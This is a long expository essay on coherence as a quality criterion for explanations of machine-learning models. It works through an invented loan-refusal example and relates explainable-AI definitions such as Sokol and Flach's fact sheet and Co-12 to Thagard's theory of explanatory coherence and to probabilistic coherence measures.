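# Coherence as a quality criterion for machine-learning explanations, and the explainability fact sheet

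## Explanations of machine-learning models and how they are judged

An explanation of a machine-learning model is coherent when it fits what its recipient already knows and believes. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests such explanations, consider coherence a quality of good explanations, and many call it plausibility. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) list coherence among eleven usability criteria on a form for describing explanation methods. They call the recipient the explainee. An explainee's mental model consists of their beliefs about the subject of the prediction or how the system works.

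A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new ones. Some of these rules are short enough to read, but nobody can follow a neural network's calculations from input to output. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as Molnar (2025) notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a system needs explanation when the people who set the problem could not write down everything they cared about. They call this incompleteness. Not every opaque system needs explanation. Postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance run without it, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has earned the system trust. Incompleteness also differs from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can quantify, as they do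 when estimating a missile's position. A lender who wants a fair model usually has no complete formal statement of fairness to test it against. If the lender can see the reasons for particular refusals, someone may at least spot a reason that should not have been used.

Lenders also have legal reasons to explain their decisions. In the United States, a creditor that turns down a consumer must state the "principal reasons", a duty that dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the rule, withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation. The duty to give reasons still applies after both changes, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. From 1 January 2027, banks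 in Colorado will also have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data used to deny a loan, and offer a way to correct errors, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

### A refused loan

In an invented example, a bank's model refuses a loan based on four features of the application. Each feature has a score for its influence on the decision, and a negative score means it pushed towards refusal. By assumption, the method that produced the scores introduced no error, so they accurately describe what the model did. Before seeing the scores, a loan officer uses experience to rank the features by importance.

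| Feature | True attribution | Place by size | Place the officer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device used to apply | −0.35 | 1 | 4 |
| Number of active loans | −0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Income | −0.20 | 3 | 2 |
| Age | −0.05 | 4 | 3 |

The two orders differ only in the position of the device, which had the most influence on the refusal but which the officer would have put last.

It can be reasonable for such a model to use the device. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships first and collects payment later. Customers on Apple's iOS defaulted less often than customers on Android, and the difference in default rates was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and customers at the 80th percentile. Income probably explains the difference, because owning an iOS device is one of the best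 predictors of being in the top quarter of incomes. The device therefore stands in for income data that a shop would struggle to collect. Berg and colleagues also expect regulators to watch whether such data stand in for characteristics that lenders may not legally use. The officer's surprise could therefore mean that the officer doesn't know about a real pattern, or that the model is using something it shouldn't.

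A US bank would have to keep the device in its notice even if it surprised the applicant in the same way. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule, requires creditors to disclose the actual reasons even when the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. It gives "age of automobile" as an example.

### Kinds of explanation

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. In their notation, a model *f* takes an input *x*, here the loan application, and returns a prediction *f(x)*, here the refusal. An explanation method *e* takes the prediction, and usually some access to the model, and returns the explanation *e(f(x))*. Some methods need only the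 model's outputs for the inputs they send it, while others use its internal workings. Many methods also need sample data to compare the input with.

The scores in the loan case are a **feature attribution**, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on the prediction. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one way of computing such numbers for denial notices, and Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct it. The procedure starts from the profile of an applicant who would have been approved. It changes that profile's values, one factor at a time, to those of the refused applicant and records how much the model's score changes at each step. The order of the changes can matter, so the procedure averages each factor's effect over all possible orders. The averages add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. A different approved profile would give different numbers,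 so even a correct attribution explains the refused applicant's score only relative to the chosen profile.

When the input is an image, the features are pixels or patches, and researchers usually draw the attribution over the picture as a **heatmap**. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GradCAM, an algorithm that highlights the regions of an image that mattered to a neural network's classification. On a photograph labelled "dog", the bright area might cover the animal's head or the leash.

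A **surrogate** is a simple model that approximates a complex one, so that people can read the simple one instead. The bank could fit a small decision tree to its model's decisions on thousands of applications, with branches such as "if the applicant has more than three active loans, refuse". The LIME method also fits a simple model, but only to the complex model's behaviour near one input.

A **counterfactual explanation** states what would have to differ in the input for the prediction to change. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) gives the example of a refused borrower who is told that the bank would have granted the loan if their debt-to-income ratio had been below 33%. Another version adds that the borrower could reach that ratio by paying off the car loan. European law tends to favour counterfactual explanations. The Court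 of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficient explanation, and suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

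A **prototype** is a representative example that the person receiving the explanation can compare with the case at hand. In a demonstration in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a paper on a software toolkit, a loan officer compares an applicant called Robert with three earlier customers who all defaulted. The officer notices that all four had a very recent inquiry on their credit file and decides to refuse the loan. There is some reason for caution about this comparison, because one of the earlier customers has a similarity score of 0.69 out of 1 and the other two score only about 0.11.

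A **concept-based explanation** uses properties that people have words for instead of raw inputs. For example, it might say that the network labelled the picture "zebra" largely because it detected stripes. A **text explanation** is a justification in ordinary language, such as a language model's paragraph on why the bank refused the loan. Dembinsky and colleagues do not count sentences made by inserting attribution scores into a fixed template as text explanations, because these contain nothing beyond the scores, which they would evaluate directly.

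All the loan examples except the bank's decision tree are local explanations, meaning that each explains one prediction. A global explanation, *e(f)*, covers the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect people to want a local explanation when they need a justification for one decision, and a global one when they are doing science or looking for bias. Permutation feature importance, a common global method, shuffles the values of one feature among the cases in a data sample and measures how much the model's error grows. If shuffling income across all applicants barely increases the error of the bank's model, income matters little to the model overall, though it can still have a large effect on the prediction for one applicant.

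Every method so far is post-hoc, meaning that it can work on a finished model. The alternative is to train a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression with few terms, in which case the model is its own explanation and *e* = *f*. The distinction is not sharp. Molnar shows that for a linear regression, multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives exactly the same numbers as Shapley values, a well-known post-hoc attribution method. A readable type of model also stops being readable when it grows to hundreds of terms.

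### Criteria and metrics

Because explanations can take so many forms, the bank needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. A criterion is a general quality that a good explanation should have, such as brevity, coherence or faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does. A metric is a procedure for giving a particular explanation or method a numerical score on a criterion. For example, counting the features in an explanation is a metric for brevity.

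One criterion can have many metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed the literature on evaluation without human participants and found more than 400 metrics in 362 publications. They sorted these into 41 groups under seven criteria, and 12 of the groups relate to plausibility. Few of the metrics have a threshold for what counts as a good score.

The metrics for one criterion can also contradict each other. Suppose a different, simpler model adds 0.7 to a refusal score if the applicant has a past default, a past bankruptcy or both, and adds 0.3 for low income. An applicant with all three problems scores 1.0. One explanation names only the default, and another names only the income. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two faithfulness metrics that could apply here. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the named feature is kept, and a smaller fall is better. The score falls by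 0.3 for the default and by 0.7 for income, so the default explanation scores better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the named feature is deleted, and a larger fall is better. Deleting the default changes nothing, because the bankruptcy still adds the 0.7, while deleting income lowers the score by 0.3, so the income explanation scores better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two metrics and between each of them and a third. They conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness does not specify exactly what an explanation claims about the model.

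### Three levels of evaluation

Metrics computed without human participants are only one way to judge an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by how closely they resemble real use, and most later surveys use the same scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with their intended users on the real task. For example, loan officers would decide real applications with and without the explanations, and researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline by asking how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and costs the most.

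Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people instead of experts and a simplified task instead of the real job. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read 32 scenarios in which a bank official gives a customer feedback on a loan application described by five features. For each scenario, they choose which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to the customer. A stricter version shows participants an explanation and an input and asks them to predict the model's output. The difference matters for coherence because people could easily prefer the explanation that matches their expectations and still be unable to predict the output.

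Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. A program computes a proxy, such as the number of features in an explanation, or the agreement between a method's ranking of the loan features and a ranking the officer wrote last year. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once studies with people have shown that the type of explanation works.

Researchers often skip user studies. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that one in five evaluated it with users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower figure of 128 papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%. This is probably an undercount, because the search only picked up papers with a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment"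 in the title or abstract, whereas Nauta and colleagues read the main text. Even among the 128 papers, thirteen do not give the number of participants, and many of the tests amounted to asking people whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

One in three papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look right. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the attitude behind much of the field's evaluation as "you'll know it when you see it". An author who prints a heatmap because it highlights the dog and not the leash is in effect applying the coherence criterion, with the author as the only explainee.

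### What an explanation should fit

A better assessment requires someone to write down the expectation that the explanation should match, called the reference explanation. Many papers call it ground truth, but that name does not suit the officer's list, which records a belief and is wrong about the model. Suh and colleagues did not count comparison with human annotations as a test with humans. This is reasonable, because nobody reads the explanation in such a comparison.

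In the loan case, it is not obvious whose list to use. The applicant might have put income first, and an analyst who had read Berg and colleagues might have put the device near the top, so the same four scores would be coherent for one person and incoherent for another. It is also unclear whether the officer's list expresses a belief about why borrowers default or about which inputs the bank's model uses, and an officer could hold quite different views on the two.

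Coherence also depends on which aspects of the explanation are compared with the officer's beliefs. If the officer expects all four features to count against this applicant, the explanation matches completely on direction. It matches on the relative order of loans, income and age, but not on the most important feature. Metrics based on different comparisons would therefore give different results. The officer may revise the list after hearing that the device tracks income, so a test would have to specify whether the explanation should fit the officer's initial or revised beliefs. Without a definition of what it means for an explanation to fit a person's beliefs, a coherence score could be measuring any of these things.

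## Explanatory coherence in philosophy and psychology

Philosophers and psychologists had described in detail how beliefs fit together long before researchers in explainable AI began using the word "coherence". Paul Thagard's *Explanatory coherence* (1989) proposed a theory of how people accept and reject hypotheses in science and everyday life. In this theory, two propositions cohere when they hold together and incohere when they resist holding together. Explanation is the main source of coherence. For example, "the applicant has too many active loans" coheres with "the bank refused the loan" because the loans would explain the refusal.

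### The seven principles

Ranney and Thagard (1988), in *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision in Naïve Physics*, summarise the theory's original principles, which in plain words are these:

1. Symmetry. Coherence runs both ways. If a hypothesis coheres with a fact, the fact coheres with the hypothesis, and the same goes for incoherence.
2. Explanation. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains. Hypotheses that explain something jointly also cohere with each other. All these bonds get weaker as the number of hypotheses in the explanation grows.
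3. Analogy. Similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
4. Data priority. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own, although a person may still end up rejecting them.
5. Contradiction. Propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. Acceptability. Whether to accept a proposition depends on how it coheres with everything else in the system.
7. System coherence. The coherence of a whole set of propositions depends on the relations between its pairs.

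The analogy principle in the 1989 article also has a negative half, under which dissimilar hypotheses about similar phenomena incohere (quoted in Mills and Gutierrez, 2016, *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*). A bank's explanations would incohere in this way if it blamed income for one refusal and the applicant's phone for a nearly identical one.

In the theory of explanatory coherence, "explains" has to mean more than "logically implies". General relativity together with today's baseball scores implies everything that general relativity implies alone, including the motion of the planets. If implication were enough, the scores would cohere with that motion. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, uses this example to restrict the theory to explanations that people actually put forward.

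The same paper drops system coherence and adds a principle of competition. Two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere by default, even if both could be true, unless an explanatory connection links them. For example, scientists treat a meteorite and a fall in sea level as rival explanations for the dinosaurs' extinction. Thagard allows for exceptions, such as a patient with two diseases. The loan model looks like another exception, because all four features pushed towards refusal and the attribution divides the influence among them. Treating the features as competitors makes sense only if the question is which one was the main reason.

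### Finding the most coherent set of beliefs

The principles establish which pairs of propositions cohere, but not which propositions a person should accept when the pairs support conflicting choices. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, formulate this choice as a problem with an exact answer.

In a finite set of propositions, any two that cohere have a positive constraint between them, and any two that incohere have a negative constraint. Each constraint has a weight that represents its strength. A division splits the propositions into an accepted set *A* and a rejected set *R*. It satisfies a positive constraint if both propositions are in the same set, and a negative constraint if they are in different sets. The coherence of the division, *W*, is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, and the most coherent division is the one with the largest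 *W*.

Suppose the loan officer is choosing between two hypotheses about the main reason for the refusal, the active loans and the device. The hypotheses contradict each other, so a negative constraint of weight 4 links them. Either would explain the refusal, so each is also linked to it. The link from the loans hypothesis has weight 3, because the officer has seen many applications fail over existing loans, and the link from the device hypothesis has weight 2. If the officer accepts the refusal as a fact, choosing the loans gives *W* = 3 + 4 = 7 and choosing the device gives *W* = 2 + 4 = 6, so the officer chooses the loans.

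The officer then resubmits the same application from a different device, and the model approves it. The device hypothesis explains this result with weight 2, but the loans hypothesis doesn't explain it. There are now four propositions and sixteen ways to divide them. In each cell below, the first number is *W* from the four constraints alone. The number in brackets adds 3 for each piece of evidence that the officer accepts, which is one way to give data priority.

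| Hypotheses accepted | Both pieces of evidence accepted | Refusal only | Resubmission result only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 8 (14) | 6 (9) | 9 (12) | 7 (7) |
| Loans | 7 (13) | 9 (12) | 6 (9) | 8 (8) |
| Both | 7 (13) | 5 (8) | 2 (5) | 0 (0) |
| Neither | 0 (6) | 2 (5) | 5 (8) | 7 (7) |

With data priority, the best division accepts the device hypothesis and both pieces of evidence, and rejects the loans hypothesis. So the officer first believed the loans hypothesis and ended up rejecting it, without changing any of the original weights.

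The result depends on the weights, though. If the link between the loans and the refusal had weight 5 instead of 3, accepting the loans hypothesis with both pieces of evidence would score 15 and beat the device hypothesis. The theory doesn't specify how strong such a link should be. Thagard's program, ECHO, uses the same default strengths in every application, 0.04 for links between coherent propositions and −0.06 for links between incoherent ones, which at least prevents anyone from tuning them to each case.

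Listing every division soon becomes impossible, since a hundred propositions have 2^100 divisions, more than 10^30. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. One approximation algorithm guarantees at least 87.8% of the greatest possible weight. ECHO has no such guarantee, but it works well in practice. It represents propositions as nodes in a network, lets linked nodes raise or lower each other's activation, and accepts the propositions whose activation ends up positive. It has handled cases from the history of science and from law with more than 150 propositions, and its networks settled in fewer than 200 rounds of updating.

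To compare sets of different sizes, Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest dividing *W* by the total weight of all the constraints. The winning division above satisfies constraints with a weight of 14 out of a possible 17, or 0.82. This ratio describes the whole division, and they would like a similar measure for a single proposition or a subset. They cannot see how to define one within the constraint model, because the standing of any hypothesis also depends on how well its competitors do. ECHO's activation levels offer a rough substitute.

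### Do people prefer simple and broad explanations?

According to the explanation principle, people should prefer explanations that need fewer hypotheses and cover more of the evidence. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested this in 1993. In one of their cases, as described in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope* (Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer, 2010), Cheryl feels tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. Participants preferred the explanation that she is pregnant, which covers all three symptoms, to a combination of mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a virus, each of which explains one.

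Thagard's theory predicts this preference, but judging by probability could produce it too. If the three separate causes were independent and each had a one-in-twenty chance, one person in 8,000 would have all three. Pregnancy is far more common than that, so a participant who cared only about likelihood would also choose it.

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo separated the effect of simplicity from that of probability, partly by asking people to diagnose aliens with invented diseases. She measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation. Other things being equal, participants preferred both simpler and more probable explanations. When the two conflicted, they needed disproportionately strong evidence of probability before they would choose the more complex explanation. In a later review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*,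 Lombrozo concludes that people rely on simplicity and breadth especially when they have no direct evidence about probabilities. Someone reading an explanation of a model's prediction usually has no such evidence.

Thagard's principles don't cover how to judge an explanation's breadth when it also predicts effects that nobody has checked for. Khemlani and colleagues studied this case with a story about wizards under a spell. One spell causes lumps and spots, and another causes lumps, spots and bumps. A wizard named Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Both spells explain his lumps, so on Thagard's account they should be equally good explanations.

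The thirty participants in the first experiment chose the spell with fewer possible effects as the most satisfying explanation on 72% of such problems, and the broader spell on 7%. On the rest they favoured neither. In another version with 26 participants, the instructions stated that each spell always causes its symptoms and that both spells are equally common, which makes them equally likely given the lumps. Participants still picked the narrower one 80% of the time. Nearly everyone chose the broader spell when only it could explain the observed symptom, so they had understood the task. People seem to count unchecked predictions against an explanation, even when the alternatives are equally likely.

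The preference for simplicity also has limits. Most of this research uses short invented cases and measures simplicity by counting causes. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* reports a study by Zemla and colleagues of everyday explanations, in which more complex explanations tended to get higher quality ratings. Internal coherence, meaning how well an explanation's parts agree with each other, was also associated with higher ratings. Cheryl's case is therefore reasonable evidence about how people choose between given diagnoses, but much weaker evidence that a customer will prefer a shorter explanation of a bank's model.

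### A measure based on probability

Thagard's calculation needs someone to supply the explanatory links and their weights. Probabilistic measures of coherence can use frequencies instead. David Glass, who has studied such measures as a way of choosing the best explanation, discusses the overlap between the evidence *E* and a hypothesis *H*:

*P*(*E* and *H*) / *P*(*E* or *H*)

The overlap is 0 if the two never occur together and 1 if they never occur apart.

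Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and refuses 200. Of the applicants, 150 have more than three active loans, and the bank refuses 100 of them. So 100 cases have both many loans and a refusal, and 250 have at least one of the two, which makes the overlap 100/250 = 0.40. Of the 1,000 applications, 600 come from a certain kind of phone, including some from applicants with many loans, and the bank refuses 180 of the 600. The overlap between the phone and refusal is 180/620, or about 0.29.

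Looking only at the refused applicants would favour the phone, since 90% of them used it and only half had many loans. The overlap measure favours the loans because 420 approved applicants also used the phone. In Thagard's account, a hypothesis gets credit for explaining a refusal, and the approvals matter only if someone adds them as further evidence.

However, the overlap would be 0.29 even if the model didn't use the phone as an input and the phone's owners had lower incomes. Thagard's theory would not count such a correlation, because it requires the hypothesis to explain the refusal. The overlap also scores each hypothesis separately, so it can't represent the competition between them. Nor does it handle growing sets of beliefs well. The natural extension to three or more propositions divides the probability that all are true by the probability that at least one is. Adding a proposition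 can never raise that ratio, whereas in the officer's case the resubmission result helped the device hypothesis to win.

Thagard has shown how to convert ECHO's input into a probabilistic network, but the network needs many conditional probabilities that may not be available. A loan officer thinking about one refusal could not estimate them, although a bank with thousands of past decisions could estimate some.

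### Coherent but false

Many philosophers have used coherence to explain when a belief is justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, coherentists hold that a belief is justified only if it belongs to a coherent system, usually one whose beliefs are logically consistent and connected by explanatory and other inductive relations. The standard objection is that a system can be coherent and still be false, like the story in a carefully plotted novel.

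The objection applies to the officer's sixteen divisions. Without the bonus for evidence, the highest score is 9, and two divisions reach it. One accepts the loans hypothesis and rejects the resubmission result, while the other accepts the device hypothesis and rejects the proposition that the bank refused the loan. Swapping the accepted and rejected sets also never changes *W*, because propositions on the same side stay together and propositions on opposite sides stay apart.

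Thagard and Verbeurgt accept that truth is correspondence to a world independent of anyone's mind, and that coherence alone could fail to reach it. They reply that real coherence problems are "discriminating", meaning that they favour some elements, such as the results of observation and experiment, without guaranteeing their acceptance. Because the world partly causes observations, a system that gives them priority has some connection to the world. In the loan example, with any bonus above 1 per piece of evidence, the best division groups the device hypothesis with both facts.

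How much this helps depends on what counts as data. Ranney and Thagard used ECHO to model a student they call Pat, who predicted that a heavy object dropped by a briskly walking man would fall straight down, when in fact it keeps moving forward as it falls. Pat seemed to remember seeing such objects fall straight down, so Ranney and Thagard entered this false belief as evidence, with the priority that evidence receives. Later, while thinking about an object thrown upwards at an angle, Pat noticed that at the top of its path it moves horizontally, just like the dropped object at the moment of release. She knew that thrown objects don't fall straight down from that point, and she gave up her earlier prediction. ECHO likewise accepted the false memory at first and then rejected it.

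In this case, a larger body of better data outweighed a false piece of data. Ranney and Thagard concede that Pat might have kept her mistaken belief if she had recalled other evidence for it. They also built the network by hand from what she said while solving the problems, so the model shows that the theory can describe her change of mind, which is easier than predicting it. Giving priority to data protects people from pure invention, but much less from a shared misconception that they all think they have observed.

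Thagard (2006) later gave a narrower answer in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*. He argues that only explanatory coherence in which the explanations describe mechanisms leads even to approximate truth. An officer who understood how the bank's model computes its score would meet this condition better than one who knew only which applicants it tends to refuse.

### From Thagard to explainable AI

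Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought these ideas to researchers who build explanation methods. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences and complained that most work in explainable AI relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Two of the review's main findings bear on coherence. First, people find causes more satisfying than statistical relationships, and the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person. Second, explanations are social, so an explainer adapts them to what they think the other person believes.

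Miller's review presents Thagard's theory alongside Cheryl's symptoms in its discussion of how people evaluate explanations. Miller describes the seven principles as concerning how explanations relate to prior belief, and concludes that people more readily accept explanations consistent with what they already believe. This follows from the theory in many cases, and it is a useful warning to a designer who has never thought about the explainee. But it is a much narrower idea than Thagard's, and it is close to what "coherence" now means in explainable AI.

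If coherence means agreement with prior belief, an explanation that names the device is incoherent in the officer's case, because the officer expected the loans. It remains incoherent after the resubmission if the reference explanation is still the officer's original list. Thagard's calculation treats the expectation as one of several considerations. The expectation favors the loans hypothesis at first, but the new evidence outweighs it. Defining coherence as agreement with prior belief leaves out the evidence and the competing hypotheses, and makes the expectation the standard that an explanation has to meet. The narrower definition does have a practical advantage. Thagard and Verbeurgt could not define the coherence of a single hypothesis in their model, but a program can compare one explanation with one list in a fraction of a second.

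## What coherence means in explainable AI

Criterion U7 on the fact sheet defines coherence in a single paragraph containing several claims, not all of which fit together easily.

### The fact sheet's definition

Sokol and Flach observe that many people already hold beliefs about the subject of a model's predictions. They call these beliefs the explainee's mental model of the domain and require an explanation to be consistent with it. For the loan officer, the domain is why borrowers default, not which inputs the bank's model uses. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) instead defines a mental model as basically a user's understanding of the AI system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) covers both the domain and the system, describing mental models as internal representations that people build to understand, explain and predict systems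 or phenomena. If an officer thinks that phones reveal nothing about default but knows that the bank's model uses them, the device's high score conflicts with the first belief but agrees with the second.

U7 also specifies that an explanation system can be consistent with the explainee's beliefs only if it contains the explainee's mental model, because otherwise "there is nothing to be coherent with". *Metrics for Explainable AI* uses the term "user model" for a computer's model of a user's mental model. The bank could build one by asking the officer to rank the features before showing the scores, or it could store a typical ranking for each job in advance.

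The condition is too strong if it means that an explanation can agree with its explainee only when the system has a user model. In the loan case, the attribution puts loans, income and age in the same order as the officer does, although the method had no information about the officer. The condition makes more sense as a claim about design, because a system without a user model cannot check whether its explanation agrees with the explainee, or adjust it when it doesn't. An evaluator doesn't need the system to have a user model, because someone outside the system can keep the officer's list and make the comparison afterwards.

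The definition then distinguishes between expected and unexpected predictions. If people expected the prediction, the reasoning behind it mostly doesn't matter, unless it contradicts itself or general knowledge. If the prediction surprises them, they compare the explanation with their own beliefs to understand what happened, and the system should find and fill the gaps in their knowledge. For example, an applicant who expects a refusal after missing several payments may hardly look at the four scores, while one with a clean record will look for the reason and see a phone listed first.

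The surprised applicant already thinks the bank should have approved the loan, so a coherent explanation can't just repeat their beliefs. It has to tell them something new, such as the link between devices and income, and it may fit their beliefs better once they have learned from it. U7 therefore requires agreement with a person's existing beliefs and, in some cases, a change in those beliefs. Under the fact sheet's separate novelty criterion, explanations should stay consistent with the mental model as long as that model is correct, a qualification that U7 lacks. Applying this qualification requires someone to judge whether the explainee is right.

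Sokol and Flach took these claims about people from earlier literature and did not test them. Like Miller, they expect people to accept an explanation more readily when it matches their beliefs, which would apply to false explanations as much as true ones.

Finally, Sokol and Flach concede that coherence is "highly subjective", but they want every explanation to respect universal laws, such as the order of numbers. An explanation would fail this minimum requirement if it attributed a refusal to five active loans exceeding a limit of six. People can notice this error without a user model, so the requirement is an exception to the condition that Sokol and Flach set earlier in the same paragraph. It also excludes very little, since all 24 possible rankings of the four loan features respect the order of numbers.

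The explainee may have no relevant belief. Sokol and Flach mention that the opposite of a concept is usually ill-defined, and ask what "not-a-car" would be. Someone who knows what a car looks like may not know what to expect from an explanation of why a network labelled a picture "not a car".

### Functional and structural mental models

U7 divides mental models into functional and structural ones, following *Tell me more?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012). People with a functional model know how to interact with something but not how it works in detail. An applicant has a functional model of the bank's system if they know that paying off a loan before reapplying tends to help. People with a structural model understand how and why the system works. An analyst has one if they know that the attribution measures each feature's effect relative to an approved applicant.

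A functional model contains fewer beliefs that an explanation can agree or conflict with. The applicant can judge the claim that the bank would have approved the same application with two fewer active loans. But the applicant has no view on whether the score for active loans should be −0.30 or −0.15, while the analyst might object to either. Asking applicants whether an attribution seems right would therefore reveal little about its numbers.

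A functional mental model can also become a structural one. *Tell me more?* reports a study in which researchers gave people structural knowledge of a music recommender. The participants quickly built sound mental models of its reasoning, and those whose models improved most were significantly more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. The researchers judged a mental model by how well it matched the recommender, so they wanted people's beliefs to move towards the system. U7 mostly requires the system to move towards people's beliefs, and it starts from their beliefs about the domain rather than about the system.

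People also need prior knowledge to understand an explanation, and this is easy to confuse with coherence. Sokol and Flach's later paper, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), defines explainability as a process of reaching understanding by reasoning about transparent information, adjusted to the explainee's background knowledge. To reason about a linear model, for example, people need to know what its coefficients mean, why the features should be on a common scale and what happens when features are correlated. They also need to know enough about the domain to understand what the features are. Someone could know all this and still disagree with everything the model has learned.

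Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, tie understanding more closely to agreement. They call an explanation plausible if it aligns with human intuition, and argue that it must be plausible before it can be intelligible. Their example of an implausible explanation is that a model considers a student disengaged because the student did well on a problem. They call this nonsensical, but a teacher could easily understand it. Likewise, the loan officer is surprised because they understand that the device counted most against the applicant. It seems better to treat intelligibility and coherence as separate qualities.

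### Whose beliefs count

Nauta and colleagues include coherence in Co-12, their list of twelve properties of good explanations, and cite the fact sheet as one of their sources. They define an explanation as coherent to the extent that it is consistent with "relevant background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus". This differs from U7 mainly by including consensus, which adds what a community believes to what one explainee believes. Most of the evaluations without participants that they list under coherence compare explanations with an annotated data set, so the standard is what the annotators expect rather than what the explainee or the community believes. If the bank asked a credit expert to write the annotations, coherence would mean agreement with that expert.

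In the loan case, the result depends heavily on whose expectations are used. Suppose the applicant expects income to count most, followed by loans, age and the device. The officer's list is the same except that loans come before income. An auditor who has read the study of online shoppers by Berg and colleagues expects the device to come first, followed by loans, income and age. The four features form six pairs, and a simple way to compare the explanation with a person's list is to count the pairs that both put in the same order. The explanation matches the applicant's list on two pairs, the officer's on three and the auditor's on all six.

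Under U7, each of these results is correct for the person concerned, and the explanation is neither coherent nor incoherent in general. The Co-12 definition also allows coherence to be judged against general consensus. If lenders generally agree that loans and income are good reasons for refusing an application and that a phone is not, the explanation conflicts with the consensus but agrees completely with the auditor, and the definition has no rule for deciding between them. The definition also includes both knowledge, which is normally true, and beliefs and consensus, which may be false. If only knowledge counted, the applicant's and the officer's mistakes would be ignored, and coherence would mean agreement with whoever is best informed.

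The difference from U7 is partly one of emphasis, since U7 also mentions general knowledge, and Nauta and colleagues summarise coherence as plausibility or reasonableness to users. In practice, though, a researcher who follows U7 has to ask the applicant, the officer and the auditor separately, and may find that they need different explanations. A researcher who relies on one expert's reference explanation can reuse it, but won't learn whether the three need different explanations.

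*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Co-12 list to explanations that people obtain by prompting a language model. It defines coherence as alignment with user expectations and prior knowledge, with no mention of consensus. It also lists the audiences an explanation might have. The loan officer would be an "executor", who makes decisions using the system's output, and the auditor an "examiner". The applicant is harder to place, because the paper describes "decision subjects", the obvious category, as people whose data helped to train the model, which may not be true of someone the bank has just refused.

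According to Nejadgholi and colleagues, examiners want to know whether a decision follows policy and whether the system reached it validly. The auditor may expect the model to use the device and still think that it shouldn't. The explanation would then match the auditor's beliefs about what the model does but conflict with their view of what it should do. Neither U7 nor the Co-12 definition addresses this conflict.

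When a person disagrees with an explanation, it is also unclear which should take priority. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, suggest that this should depend on whether the model is being debugged, evaluated or deployed. They consider systems that explain a model through a set of rules and let users respond with a rule of their own. While a developer is debugging the model, the user's rule should take priority over the existing ones. When a small group of users is evaluating it, neither should automatically take priority, and after deployment to many users, the existing rules should. The feedback changes only the rules that describe the model, so they can become less accurate over time. If a bank edited these rules to suit its loan officers, the officers would agree with the explanations more often, but the model would still refuse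 the same applicants.

### Other uses of the word

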